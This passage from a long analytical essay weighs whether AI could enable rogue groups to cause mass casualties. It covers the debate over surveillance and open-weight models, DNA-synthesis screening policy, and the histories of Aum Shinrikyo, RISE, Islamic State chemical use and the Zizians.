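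One commenter cites Gwern's essays and dismisses the worry, arguing that murderers who wanted to maximise suffering would already be using more effective methods than mass shootings. The original poster answers that the danger comes from someone who values harm for its own sake, and that one such person might be enough. Terrorists with political goals are not the poster's concern. Another participant objects that mass shooters seldom have such an abstract motive and typically have a traumatic past, a personal crisis and easy access to guns.

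Another participant estimates the odds of personally obtaining such an AI by befriending a technology billionaire. The estimate multiplies the chances of meeting the billionaire (1%), becoming a trusted ally (0.5%), the billionaire being first to build the system (2%) and a successful betrayal (5%), which gives one in 20 million. The participant thinks total dedication might improve this to one in 10,000, in which case a hundred equally dedicated people acting independently would have about a 1% chance that at least one succeeds. The participants have no data for any of these figures. The one in 20 million is one person's chance by a single route, so it isn't directly comparable with the one in eight, which is meant as the chance that anyone at all succeeds.

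### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason for calm. They compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet, and argue that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model.

One example is a fraudulent email that tricks an employee into giving up a password. The attacker gathers public information about the employee, writes a persuasive message and uses the stolen password. A model asked to write the message lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, because only the attacker knows how the tasks fit together. A model strict enough to refuse would also refuse honest customers. Companies protect themselves better with email filters, secure browsers and staff training, which also work against fraudsters who don't use AI.

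Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. They accept that the threat is real and that terrorists will probably find some use for language models, but they say bioterrorism is not an AI risk "any more than it is an internet risk". Restrictions on dangerous materials and equipment stop an attacker whether the instructions came from a book, a website or a chatbot. They also want defenders to have strong AI, for instance to find faults in software before criminals do. They therefore prefer resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, to nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands. Many people already know how to build models, and a society that relies on restricting access to them is very vulnerable when one leaks.

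The comparison with the internet assumes that AI mostly supplies information, so it is weaker if a model can guide a novice through each failure, as Amodei expects. Defences outside the model, such as controls on materials, also let more attacks through as attempts become more common. If these controls stop 99 attempts in 100, a tenfold rise in attempts will lead to ten times as many successful attacks.

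In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a biological attack depends on materials, equipment and tacit know-how, where governments can intervene without controlling AI. They expect slow economic change because companies take years to adopt a new technology, but they concede that an attacker can skip that process. They also acknowledge that AI may for a time favour attackers over poorly defended hospitals, schools and power grids.

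### A plan with six steps

A calculation shows why sceptics care so much about steps that AI does not affect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plan has six steps, all of which must succeed, and that a group has one try at each. If each step has a 50% chance of success, the whole plan has a 1.6% chance (0.5⁶). If AI raises the chance at every step to 70%, the plan's chance rises to 11.8%, more than seven times as high.

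| Chance at each of five steps | Chance at the sixth step | Chance that the plan works |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.6% |
| 70% | 70% | 11.8% |
| 70% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 1% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 30% | 5.0% |

Now suppose the sixth step is obtaining a tightly guarded material, and the group has a 1% chance of getting it with or without AI. The whole plan then has at most a 1% chance of success, however good the group becomes at everything else. This is the best argument for guarding materials and equipment. It also means that large measured gains on some steps can leave the total risk tiny.

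But the protection disappears quickly if the hard step becomes easier. If its chance of success rises from 1% to 30% while the other steps stay at 70%, the whole plan becomes thirty times as likely to succeed. Retries also improve a group's chances. If each step has a 50% chance of success and the group can try it up to three times, the group has an 87.5% chance of completing each step and a 45% chance of completing the whole plan. But every failure costs money and gives the police another chance to notice, so the need for secrecy limits the number of tries.

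GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses the results of capability tests to estimate yearly deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers. Six subject specialists and five superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, gave their own estimates alongside the author's. The report calls for better evidence to support its assumptions.

### If agents do the skilled work

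The most serious reply to the sceptics is that AI agents may soon take over the skilled steps too. Byman and Subrahmanian themselves report that advanced models increasingly outperform experts at narrow scientific tasks, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed. They add that AI may let small actors do what once required large organisations.

The reply most weakens the argument from ideology. A destructive plan needs a shared belief only because it needs several people, and an individual with capable agents would have fewer people to convince. It also weakens Gwern's argument. If terrorists avoid effective methods because the training is long and dull, an agent could do the dull part for them. Physical steps are a better barrier, since attackers must still obtain guarded materials, but an attack carried out entirely on computers has no such steps. The reply does not affect the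 argument from political aims, because more skill would not give a nationalist movement a reason to exterminate its own nation.

If an extinction proved Kallenborn and Ackerman wrong, nobody would be left to report it, so the sceptical case has to be tested against smaller events. It would be seriously weakened if untrained people using AI completed every practical stage of a harmless substitute for a dangerous project about as often as specialists. An investigation might also find that AI had done the work of an expert whom a terrorist cell lacked, or that a group without state help had carried out a destructive cyber-attack. Either finding would count heavily against the view that organisation and experience are what limit these groups.

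More propaganda, fraud and crude plots would not refute the sceptics, because Byman and Subrahmanian predict them. Juelich (2026) reports in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that Boko Haram has built AI into its combat and daily operations. This counts against the picture of terrorists as slow adopters, but not against the claim that their attacks will stay limited in scale. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* makes nine falsifiable predictions about how a first major attack might happen. Sceptics could make their view easier to test by stating in advance which steps they expect AI agents to be unable to do, and for how long.

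## The case that suppression would do more harm than the groups

Opponents of suppression include advocates of open-weight models, civil-liberties organisations and many scholars of new religious movements. They generally accept that police should arrest people who prepare attacks, but object to surveillance or bans imposed on a whole group, or on every user of a general-purpose technology, because somebody among them might do harm. Some opponents take the risk of a catastrophic attack seriously, but argue that measures strong enough to rule one out would hurt far more people than rogue groups ever have, and might fail anyway.

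### Watching everyone

A control that stops every small group has to cover everybody, since nobody knows in advance who the attackers are. Bostrom's preventive policing is the extreme case, but ordinary AI regulation could also come to cover more and more people, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls over time, as Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues explain in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). Training the language model GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later a company was offering the same performance for a tenth of the price. If costs keep falling, a law that covers every model above a fixed level of ability will eventually apply to small firms, then to clubs and perhaps to private citizens. Bernardi and colleagues call government oversight of ever-smaller developers "both difficult and undesirable".

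Would-be mass murderers are also so rare that even an accurate screening system would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people in a country of 100 million are planning a catastrophic attack. A system that detects 99 of them and wrongly flags only one innocent person in a thousand would still flag about 100,000 innocent people. Only about one suspect in a thousand would be a real attacker. A second check, equally accurate and independent of the first, would leave about 100 innocent people and 98 attackers, but officials would have to look closely into the lives of about 100,000 innocent people to carry it out.

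The officials might also abuse what they find. From 1956 to 1971 the FBI ran a secret programme, COINTELPRO, against domestic groups and people it considered subversive, including Martin Luther King. Later governments would also inherit any surveillance system built to catch terrorists, and their idea of a dangerous group may be very different.

Those who fear catastrophe reply that deaths are irreversible, whereas courts and voters can correct an abuse of power. They can add that a government caught unprepared by a first attack would probably panic and impose harsher surveillance than it would have planned calmly. This is a good argument for limited powers, agreed in advance and subject to courts, but a poor one for permanent mass surveillance. A government able to watch everyone could also suppress the opposition that was supposed to correct it, which could make its abuses irreversible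 too.

### Who would hold the technology

If only a few companies and states may hold powerful AI, fewer people can misuse it, but those few gain power over everyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a would-be dictator who needs an obedient AI, and such a person is more likely to be a head of government or a chief executive than a cult leader. Bernardi and colleagues list wider sharing of decision-making power among the benefits of open release, along with innovation, less market concentration and outside scrutiny of the models. Open tools also bring in people from outside the usual centres of AI development. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a count of nearly 150,000 open generative-AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2024, almost double the previous year's, with a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America.

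Özcan and colleagues still think it is a mistake to release the most capable models without restrictions. Nobody can recall the weights once they are public, and even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they adapt it. They warn that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear harm could have serious consequences. Under their tiered system, developers would publish weights only if they had credible evidence that they could manage the risks. Otherwise, they would restrict access or withhold the model.

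Advocates of openness will object that if the leading companies and their governments judge that evidence, the tiers give the decision to the people whose power openness was meant to limit. But open weights spread power only partly. Someone who downloads a model usually doesn't get the training data, and doesn't get the computing power to make the next model. New open models will appear only as long as some rich company or state chooses to publish them. Fear of concentrated power is therefore as good a reason for independent testing and competition law as for open release.

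### Treating belief and dissent as extremism

Since cases such as Waco, scholars of new religious movements have worried that suppression may make a closed group more hostile. Such groups often expect persecution. When police raid one because of its beliefs, they confirm what the leader has been predicting, and members who argued for contact with outsiders lose the argument.

The same reasoning applies to people who oppose AI. Hundreds of millions of people worry about what it will do to their jobs, their towns or their children, and only a few have allegedly turned to violence over it. People are more likely to move from protest to violence when they decide that protest cannot work, as some opponents of nuclear power did in the 1970s after governments used force against peaceful demonstrations. If a government classed trade unionists, environmental campaigners or AI-safety activists as extremists,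 it would give the angriest of them a reason to give up on protest. It would also lose the goodwill of many people whose complaints are often justified.

The evidence for this mechanism is hard to interpret because governments tend to crack down on groups that already alarm them, so some of the violence that follows a raid would have happened anyway. Tolerance also would not pacify a group that wants mass death for its own reasons. Both sides can agree that police should investigate conduct, such as threats or attempts to buy restricted materials, rather than doctrine. But suspicious conduct may appear only when a plan is well advanced, so people who expect very destructive weapons want to intervene earlier.

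### The same tools for defenders

Restrictions also take AI away from people who would use it for protection. Bernardi and colleagues point out that if a developer removes a model's knowledge of viruses to hinder a bioterrorist, students and scientists who want to fight disease lose it too. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) calls for at least as much attention to how AI can provide more solutions as to how it threatens biosecurity. In computer security, nearly all the same tools are useful for defense and attack, since a program that finds a fault can help the owner repair it or an intruder exploit it.

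However, attackers can still have an advantage when defenders have equal access to AI models. Suppose a new model reveals a fault in software that 1,000 hospitals use, and 95% of them repair it promptly. An attacker still has 50 hospitals to choose from. Bernardi and colleagues want defenders to use the most advanced systems to find and fix weaknesses before widely available models become good enough to exploit them. This works only if defenders get access before everyone else, so they recommend staged release, in which a company widens access to a new model gradually. The argument from defence therefore favours broad access after defenders have had a head start, rather than full openness from the outset.

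### Protecting targets and materials

Besides restraint, Bernardi and colleagues propose adaptation, which means reducing the harm from AI abilities that have already spread. They distinguish this from measures that change which abilities exist and who has them. Climate policy has the same division between building flood defences and cutting emissions. They look for ways to intervene at each stage of a harmful event. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly, defence stops it from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage if it succeeds. One of their worked examples is a terrorist cyber-attack on essential services, and the scheme fits a biological attack equally well.

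| Stage | Cyber-attack on essential services | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Cross-border prosecution, better detection of intruders | Checks on orders for synthetic DNA |
| Defence | AI that finds and repairs faults, shared warnings | Early detection of outbreaks, vaccines |
| Remedy | Backup power for hospitals, rehearsed repairs | Spare hospital capacity, treatment |

Hardly any of these measures require the authorities to know which group is dangerous. Many also help against accidents, criminals, hostile states and natural epidemics, so the money is not wasted if no terrorist ever attacks. The approach has since spread in biosecurity. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) organises a programme for the United States around prevention, detection, attribution, response and resilience.

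Resilience is a weak defence against a catastrophe that kills most people, because societies usually adapt by suffering a harm, studying it and doing better next time. Bernardi and colleagues concede much of this, noting that it took decades to act on the known dangers of smoking, that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond, and that some damage may be permanent. They therefore present adaptation as a complement to controls on the most advanced models, not a replacement. But suppression can also fail, and if a surveillance system misses one group, a country that neglected its hospitals and vaccines has little left to limit the damage.

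### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Gene-synthesis screening is the most developed example of guarding materials. Laboratories order DNA from companies that make it to a requested sequence, and the same service that speeds up vaccine research could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) traces US policy on these orders from voluntary industry practice to government action. It describes an early alarm in 2006, when a buyer obtained a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier without adequate vetting.

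Screening software compares the ordered sequence with known sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and the supplier verifies who the customer is. If the software flags an order, the supplier asks whether the customer has a legitimate use for it, but does not need to know what the customer believes.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new national policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers, as well as benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Suppliers must use screening software that the US standards institute, NIST, has verified. They must also report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.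 New benchtop machines must block jobs that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under set conditions. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and remain ineligible for up to five years.

These penalties depend on federal funding, which is the policy's largest gap. Private companies, privately funded laboratories and individuals fall outside it, although President Trump's order of May 2025 aimed to extend screening to research without federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25% of US work on human pathogens is done without such money. A rogue group is unlikely to hold a federal grant, so the policy will stop it only where suppliers choose to screen all their customers. NTI observes that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and wants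 Congress to merge two pending bipartisan bills into a law that covers every supplier.

Wang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report on the policy, quotes several scientists who welcome it but see other weaknesses. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks some key terms are too vague to stop a determined attacker. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy applies only in the United States and does not cover benchtop machines already in use. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will have the money for its new duties. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, reports that updated screening tools performed well in tests on AI-designed sequences but calls for new approaches as the technology changes.

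Rules abroad are uneven. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes British guidance from October 2024 that addresses all suppliers and users and calls for an identity check on every order. France has added synthetic DNA to its controlled lists but, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, has not told suppliers how to screen. Hopkins thinks foreign companies may adopt screening anyway to keep access to the American market.

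Screening looks like good value. Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, cite a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent, though any such figure depends on a guess about how likely a rare disaster is. Screening will still miss some dangerous orders. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set two targets for 2030: over 80% of companies screen orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of companies screened and 90% of those caught a given order, 72% of all companies would stop it. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want to keep attackers from learning which suppliers are lax. Gronvall calls screening one tool among many, and would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness.

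The history of screening gives some support to the view that defence lags behind attack. More than twenty years will have passed between the smallpox purchase and full enforcement of the new policy, which the White House issued 15 months after its own deadline. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) finds that US biosecurity tools "have not kept pace with technological advancements". But the delay came from politics and money rather than technical obstacles. A government that is slow to regulate a few hundred suppliers is unlikely to be quicker or more careful at watching its whole population.

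### Helping fringe technology groups

Some opponents of suppression want authorities to support fringe technology groups, not just leave them alone. They argue that these groups are dangerous mostly because they make mistakes, and that advice can reduce those mistakes. A hobbyist who accidentally weakens a model's safety training, as Özcan and colleagues describe, needs someone to point out the mistake.

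Support would also keep skilled people in lawful work. Amateurs who retrain models or run home laboratories teach themselves skills that universities, companies and safety institutes need, and they sometimes test things that nobody at those institutions has thought to test. A ban leaves them with the same skills but fewer legal ways to use them, and it may make them resentful.

Members of a hobby community may also be the first to notice that a newcomer is asking alarming questions. They are more likely to report it if they know an official they trust and do not expect the report to lead to a raid on everyone. Through regular contact, the authorities also learn what normal activity looks like. Without that knowledge, they can find it hard to tell a shy amateur who orders DNA for a harmless experiment from a customer with something to hide.

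Those who fear catastrophe have good reasons to be cautious about supporting these groups. Grants, training and official recognition could help a group that conceals its aims. The most dangerous people can also stay away from officials while friendlier ones give a reassuring picture. Conditions such as safety training, open premises and no access to restricted materials would reduce the first risk but not the second. Police will also be tempted to use friendly contacts as informers. Members who discover this will stop talking to officials, and people in neighbouring groups probably will too.

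## Which groups have sought mass destruction, and how far they got

How much surveillance or tolerance makes sense depends on how many groups want mass destruction and have the people and money to attempt it. If there are dozens, missing even one could be disastrous, but if only one appears in a generation, broad suppression would fall almost entirely on people who were never going to attack anyone. The historical record contains very few groups that might qualify. Aum Shinrikyo is the best documented, and analysts have drawn opposite conclusions from its failures.

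### Four aims

Groups that seek mass destruction have different aims. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, distinguishes four: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, provoking a great war, and causing human extinction. One person can hold several of these aims, though many treat only one as the final goal. Torres separates aims from motives, since a religious believer and a radical environmentalist may both want civilisation to fall. The table gives one example of each aim.

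| Aim | Who held it | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Killing most people | RISE, a small group in Chicago | Police arrested the founders in 1972, before any attack |
| Ending civilisation | Theodore Kaczynski | His bombs killed three people between 1978 and 1995 |
| Provoking a great war | Aum Shinrikyo | Nerve-gas attacks, but no war |
| Human extinction | Gaia Liberation Front | A manifesto |

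Nobody in the table came close to succeeding. Kaczynski did not even expect his bombs to bring down industrial society, but hoped for a revolution against it.

The wish for human extinction is rarer than it looks because, as Torres explained in 2016, someone who holds it must be willing to die and also want everyone else to die. Al-Qaeda does not meet both conditions because it wants to change the world and live in it. Suicide bombers usually do not either, since they die so that some larger group can prosper. Heaven's Gate, an American UFO religion, lost 39 members to collective suicide in March 1997 but had no plan to kill outsiders. Aum was ready to kill outsiders but expected its own members to survive. Torres found no notable group that met both conditions, though one could still appear.

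A group's aim also affects which weapons it would want. Kallenborn and Ackerman expect some believers to avoid weapons that ruin the Earth. Those believers have the same reason to avoid an AI system that nobody can control, because it might not spare their chosen few. Such a system would suit only a group that wanted extinction, or one that trusted God or its leader to protect it. That trust is common in apocalyptic groups, so the danger may not deter them.

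### Violent ideas with few followers

Kallenborn and Ackerman discuss three ideologies: renewal of the world through its destruction, extreme environmentalism and strong negative utilitarianism. All three have adherents, but hardly any of these adherents have done anything violent.

RISE combined the first two. It wanted to kill off humanity with disease and repopulate the Earth with a small band of enlightened revolutionaries. Its founders, two college students in Chicago, needed helpers and so had to tell other people their plan. In January 1972, some of their first few recruits went to the police and exposed the plot, which supports the argument that it is hard to assemble a group with a shared motive.

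The Gaia Liberation Front went further in words. Its manifesto calls humankind an "alien species", a "virus" and a "cancer", and its stated mission, according to the online essay *Who shapes global risk*, is to extinguish all humans. The group is remembered for its manifesto, not for any attack. Kallenborn and Ackerman quote similar statements from elsewhere in the environmental movement. In 1989 the *Earth First! Journal* printed an appeal for research on a virus that would kill only humans. Its tone suggests provocation at least as much as a plan. The Finnish writer Pentti Linkola said he would sacrifice himself at the press of a button if it meant millions of people would die. He lived as a fisherman and attacked nobody. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement also wants humanity to disappear, but only by people choosing to stop having children, and Torres notes that it rejects violence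 and coercion.

In 2025 a man with views related to negative utilitarianism bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. He acted as an individual and used conventional explosives.

Torres expects individuals with private grievances to be the most numerous kind of dangerous person in future. Torres's examples include Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder who lost a zoning dispute and drove an armoured bulldozer through several buildings in 2004, and the two teenagers who killed 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999. Torres thinks the teenagers would have pressed a doomsday button if they had had one. This can't be tested, and hating a school is very different from hating humanity. Sympathetic residents say Heemeyer took care not to hurt anyone. These cases show that enraged people sometimes prepare patiently, but we can't use them to estimate how many would want to kill everyone.

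Torres also predicts that apocalyptic movements will grow, because droughts, floods and social upheaval make prophecies of the end more believable. Such beliefs are already common in the United States, where 41% of people said in a 2010 Pew poll that Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050. But this is also a reason to doubt the prediction. Almost none of these people try to hasten the end, so something other than belief must turn a group violent.

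### How Aum Shinrikyo became violent

Shoko Asahara, a partly blind practitioner of acupuncture and Chinese medicine, founded Aum Shinrikyo as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. He attracted people who felt that their lives lacked purpose. Much of what is known about the group's weapons comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), a study by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. Bleek, who worked on the study in its early stages, reviews its first edition in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

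The group had about 4,000 members by 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995. It controlled about two dozen properties there and had offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Its senior members included a virologist, a medical doctor and a metallurgist with a doctorate. It could spend millions of dollars on weapons, which few terrorist groups have been able to do.

Asahara's prophecy changed as the group grew. In 1985 he predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers could help avert. Later he taught that it was unavoidable but that members would survive. In the final version, members were to cause the apocalypse themselves. According to Kallenborn and Ackerman, he hoped to emerge from it as a new Christ.

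The violence also developed in stages. In late 1988 a follower accidentally drowned during a ritual, and Asahara had the body burned in secret because he feared attention from the authorities. When the dead man's best friend lost faith and tried to leave, members killed him. A few months later Asahara ordered the murder of a lawyer who represented members' families. The killers also murdered the lawyer's wife and the couple's one-year-old son.

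Each crime made the next one easier and made it harder for anyone involved to leave. Bleek reports that roughly a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the killings and the later attacks themselves. Ordinary members sometimes worked in the weapons facilities, probably without knowing what they were for. Aum had 10,000 members, so about one in 800 was an attacker, and a policy aimed at all members would have mostly targeted people who knew nothing about the crimes.

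In 1990 Aum spent millions of dollars running candidates for the Japanese parliament and won very few votes. This humiliation seems to have shifted the leaders' aim from surviving the apocalypse to starting it. They had already committed murder, but the defeat changed their target from particular enemies to the public.

Some of the projects that followed were fantasy. Members visited an archive in Serbia to study Nikola Tesla's ideas about machines that cause earthquakes. They were also interested in plasma guns and in mirrors several miles wide that would float in space. The cult bought land in Australia, hoping to mine uranium, and acquired a military helicopter from the former Soviet Union. Bleek describes short attention spans and little patience with technical difficulties, habits that also appeared in the more realistic programmes.

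### Failed biology and partly successful chemistry

After the election, Asahara ordered his followers to make botulinum toxin because a disciple had named it as the most potent poison. They produced an enormous volume of liquid but never confirmed that it was poisonous, and the mice they tested it on stayed healthy. One member reportedly fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of illness. The cult still sprayed the liquid from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities did not notice the attacks.

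In the autumn of 1990 police arrested three Aum leaders for fraud in a land purchase. The police did not know that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. Aum's leaders took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled the cult's chemical and biological facilities, which interrupted the weapons programme for about two years.

When the biological work resumed in 1992, it concentrated on anthrax. In 1993 members released material from the roof of a building in a residential neighbourhood. Neighbours complained about a foul smell and a jelly-like substance falling around them, and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack in 1995. Aum's anthrax releases appear to have harmed nobody, and several members inhaled the material without ill effects. The most likely explanation for both failures is that the cult never had a harmful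 strain of either organism.

Asahara instead concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism had been a trick to make groups like his waste their time. Bleek doubts that the US government planned any such deception, but the anecdote suggests that would-be attackers also follow public discussion of which weapons are most frightening.

The chemical programme ran alongside the biological one and eventually replaced it. The cult tried to assassinate people with several chemical agents and failed, but it produced sarin, a nerve agent, in lethal quantities. Zanders (2016), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, describes three releases within about a year. In March 1994 members tried to kill the leader of a rival religious group, but the equipment failed and contaminated its operators. On 27 June 1994 a release in the town of Matsumoto killed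 seven people. On 20 March 1995 members released sarin in the Tokyo subway, which eventually killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500.

By most accounts, Aum's leaders ordered the subway attack in a hurry because they expected a police raid and hoped to disrupt it. Fear of a raid had also led them to dismantle their facilities in 1990. Aum's history therefore supports both sides of the dispute over suppression, because the threat of a raid held the programme back while the cult was weak but provoked an attack once it had a weapon ready.

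### Opposite lessons from one cult

*Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) finds that Aum had impressive resources, dedicated people and strong motivation, but still could not make a biological weapon capable of mass casualties. Rosenau infers that the task may be far harder than many had alleged. *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism* (Leitenberg, 2018) attributes the failure to the cult's lack of a dangerous pathogen and competent staff. The head of the biological work had trained in veterinary medicine and virology and had no practical experience with bacteria.

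More alarmed analysts think Aum failed through its own carelessness and that a more effective attack may follow. Muir (1999), in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, took Aum's attack as evidence that non-state groups can make chemical and biological agents. Bleek attributes Aum's biological failures about equally to bungling and to the difficulty of the task, and thinks a future group might be less inept. He also stresses that Aum's leaders failed repeatedly for years, changed their methods and tried again, and nobody stopped them.

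The disagreement is about what would have happened if Aum had corrected one mistake. If the cult lacked only a pathogen and a competent microbiologist, as Leitenberg's diagnosis suggests, it might have been one theft and one recruit away from success. But Bleek finds that it faced several other obstacles. Even with a dangerous strain, the cult would probably have struggled to grow it. If it had managed that, its members would almost certainly have infected themselves, and their crude methods would have made few other people ill. A better adviser, human or artificial, would have had to correct a series of errors, and the cult's leader would have had to be willing to listen.

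CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) also reports Danzig's explanation that biology requires "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. Aum's record fits this well, since the group had too little hands-on skill for biology but enough to make a nerve agent of limited effect. For policy, "weapons of mass destruction" is too broad a category, because a group may fail with one kind and still be dangerous with another.

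Police might have exposed Aum's weapons programme without monitoring beliefs if they had thoroughly investigated ordinary crimes and complaints. The cult had murdered a family, defrauded a landowner and covered a neighbourhood in foul-smelling slime before anyone died of sarin. Police also had material from the anthrax release for almost two years. Bleek makes a similar recommendation, comparing the case to the "broken windows" theory of policing, under which a firm response to small offences discourages larger ones. Japan took a much closer interest in the group after 1995.

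### How many others have tried

Few other non-state groups have had serious biological or chemical programmes. Bleek counts only two known non-state efforts to make and spread biological weapons through the air, or to make and spread anthrax in any form. One was Aum's, and the other was the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. If the FBI was right, the most capable biological attacker on record was an insider with no organisation behind him, who combined expertise and ill will in the way Amodei hopes will stay rare.

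In a third case, a cult used a biological agent without wanting mass death. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated restaurant food in Oregon, making about 750 people ill but killing no one. They were testing a way to keep opponents from voting in a county election.

Al-Qaeda's leaders wanted weapons that could cause mass casualties but, by Leitenberg's account, achieved little. They paid a Pakistani microbiologist to buy equipment and find a dangerous strain of anthrax, but he failed. They gave the work in Afghanistan to a man whose only experience was running urine and blood tests for the Malaysian army. An Iraqi insurgent network that Leitenberg calls Al-Abud recruited two chemists, one after the other, to make chemical weapons. Both proved incompetent, and by June 2004 American-led investigators had broken up the network.

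The Islamic State had more success with chemicals. In 2015 it made poor-quality sulphur mustard, a blistering agent. Leitenberg considers this the first such success by a non-state group since Aum made sarin about 22 years earlier. The Islamic State had advantages that a hidden cell would lack, including a large income and control of Mosul, where its people could work without police interference. Even so, the work seems to have depended on one French recruit.

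The analysis company IHS Markit counted 76 alleged chemical attacks by the Islamic State up to October 2017, 48 in Iraq and 28 in Syria. Chlorine accounted for 28 and sulphur mustard for 17, and the agent in the other 31 was not specified. Leitenberg warns that the total may be much too high. Much of the information came from the Syrian government and the Islamic State itself, which both had reasons to exaggerate, and international inspectors verified only a handful of the mustard attacks. Very few injuries and no deaths were reported.

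Counts of incidents like this one can also mislead because a single group with territory and a stock of chlorine can add dozens of entries to a dataset. A rising number of chemical incidents therefore need not mean that more groups are trying. Nearly all of these attacks were part of combat in a war that the group hoped to win, so they are evidence of ability but little evidence of how many people want a global catastrophe.

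Leitenberg concludes that the threat of non-state groups using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons was very low. After Aum and the anthrax letters, he recalls, several prominent Americans predicted a mass-casualty attack with one of these weapons within five or ten years, but none came. In 2018 he could name only al-Qaeda and the Islamic State as concerns, and both were much weakened. The warning signs he recommends watching for are a group searching for restricted materials, recruiting qualified specialists or setting up a working facility.

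His record of failed predictions is impressive, but there are too few cases to support a precise forecast. If Aum was the only group in the past fifty years to combine a wish for global catastrophe with ample money and trained staff, the obvious estimate is one such group every fifty years. But at the usual 95% confidence level, a single case is compatible with a rate anywhere from one in about 2,000 years to one in about nine. The chance that at least one more appears in the next twenty years could therefore be anywhere from 1% to 89%. Even that range assumes that the rate stays constant, an assumption that people who worry about AI reject.

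### The Zizians

All of these groups formed around religion, politics or the environment. The Zizians are the best-known violent group whose beliefs include ideas about AI. Outsiders named them after "Ziz", the alias of Jack LaSota, whom officials call their leader. WHYY's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes them as young, highly intelligent computer scientists who appear to share radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and AI. Several had spent time around the San Francisco area's rationalist community, many of whose members fear that AI will destroy humanity.

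Authorities have linked the group to six deaths. The table lists what prosecutors allege, not what a court has found.

| Place and date | Who died | Allegation | Response and progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2022 | Emma Borhanian, a member | Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham joined her in attacking their landlord, Curtis Lind, who shot her | Dao's lawyer says that Dao is not guilty; in January 2026 a judge moved the trial to August |
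| Pennsylvania, December 2022 | Richard and Rita Zajko | Their daughter Michelle Zajko took part in their murder with others | She has denied it; prosecutors charged her in June 2026 |
| California, January 2025 | Curtis Lind | Maximilian Snyder killed him | Snyder was awaiting trial in February 2026 |
| Vermont, January 2025 | David Maland, a border agent, and Felix Bauckholt, a member | Teresa Youngblut opened fire on Maland at a traffic stop; another agent shot Bauckholt | Youngblut pleaded not guilty and could face the death penalty |

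The strength of the evidence in these cases is still in dispute. The Pennsylvania district attorney acknowledged having no "smoking gun" against Zajko and described a case built over years from shell casings, messages and video (WHYY, *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group with murder*). Youngblut's lawyer has questioned the accuracy of the officers' accounts of the Vermont shooting (Keays, 2026, *‘Substantial concerns’*). The court held its first hearing in that case for more than a year on 28 September 2026 (Keays, 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*). *‘Zizian’ suspect to represent self at trial* (Washington Examiner, 2026) attributes delays in the California trial of Dao and Leatham to a dispute over Dao's mental competence and a change of lawyers.

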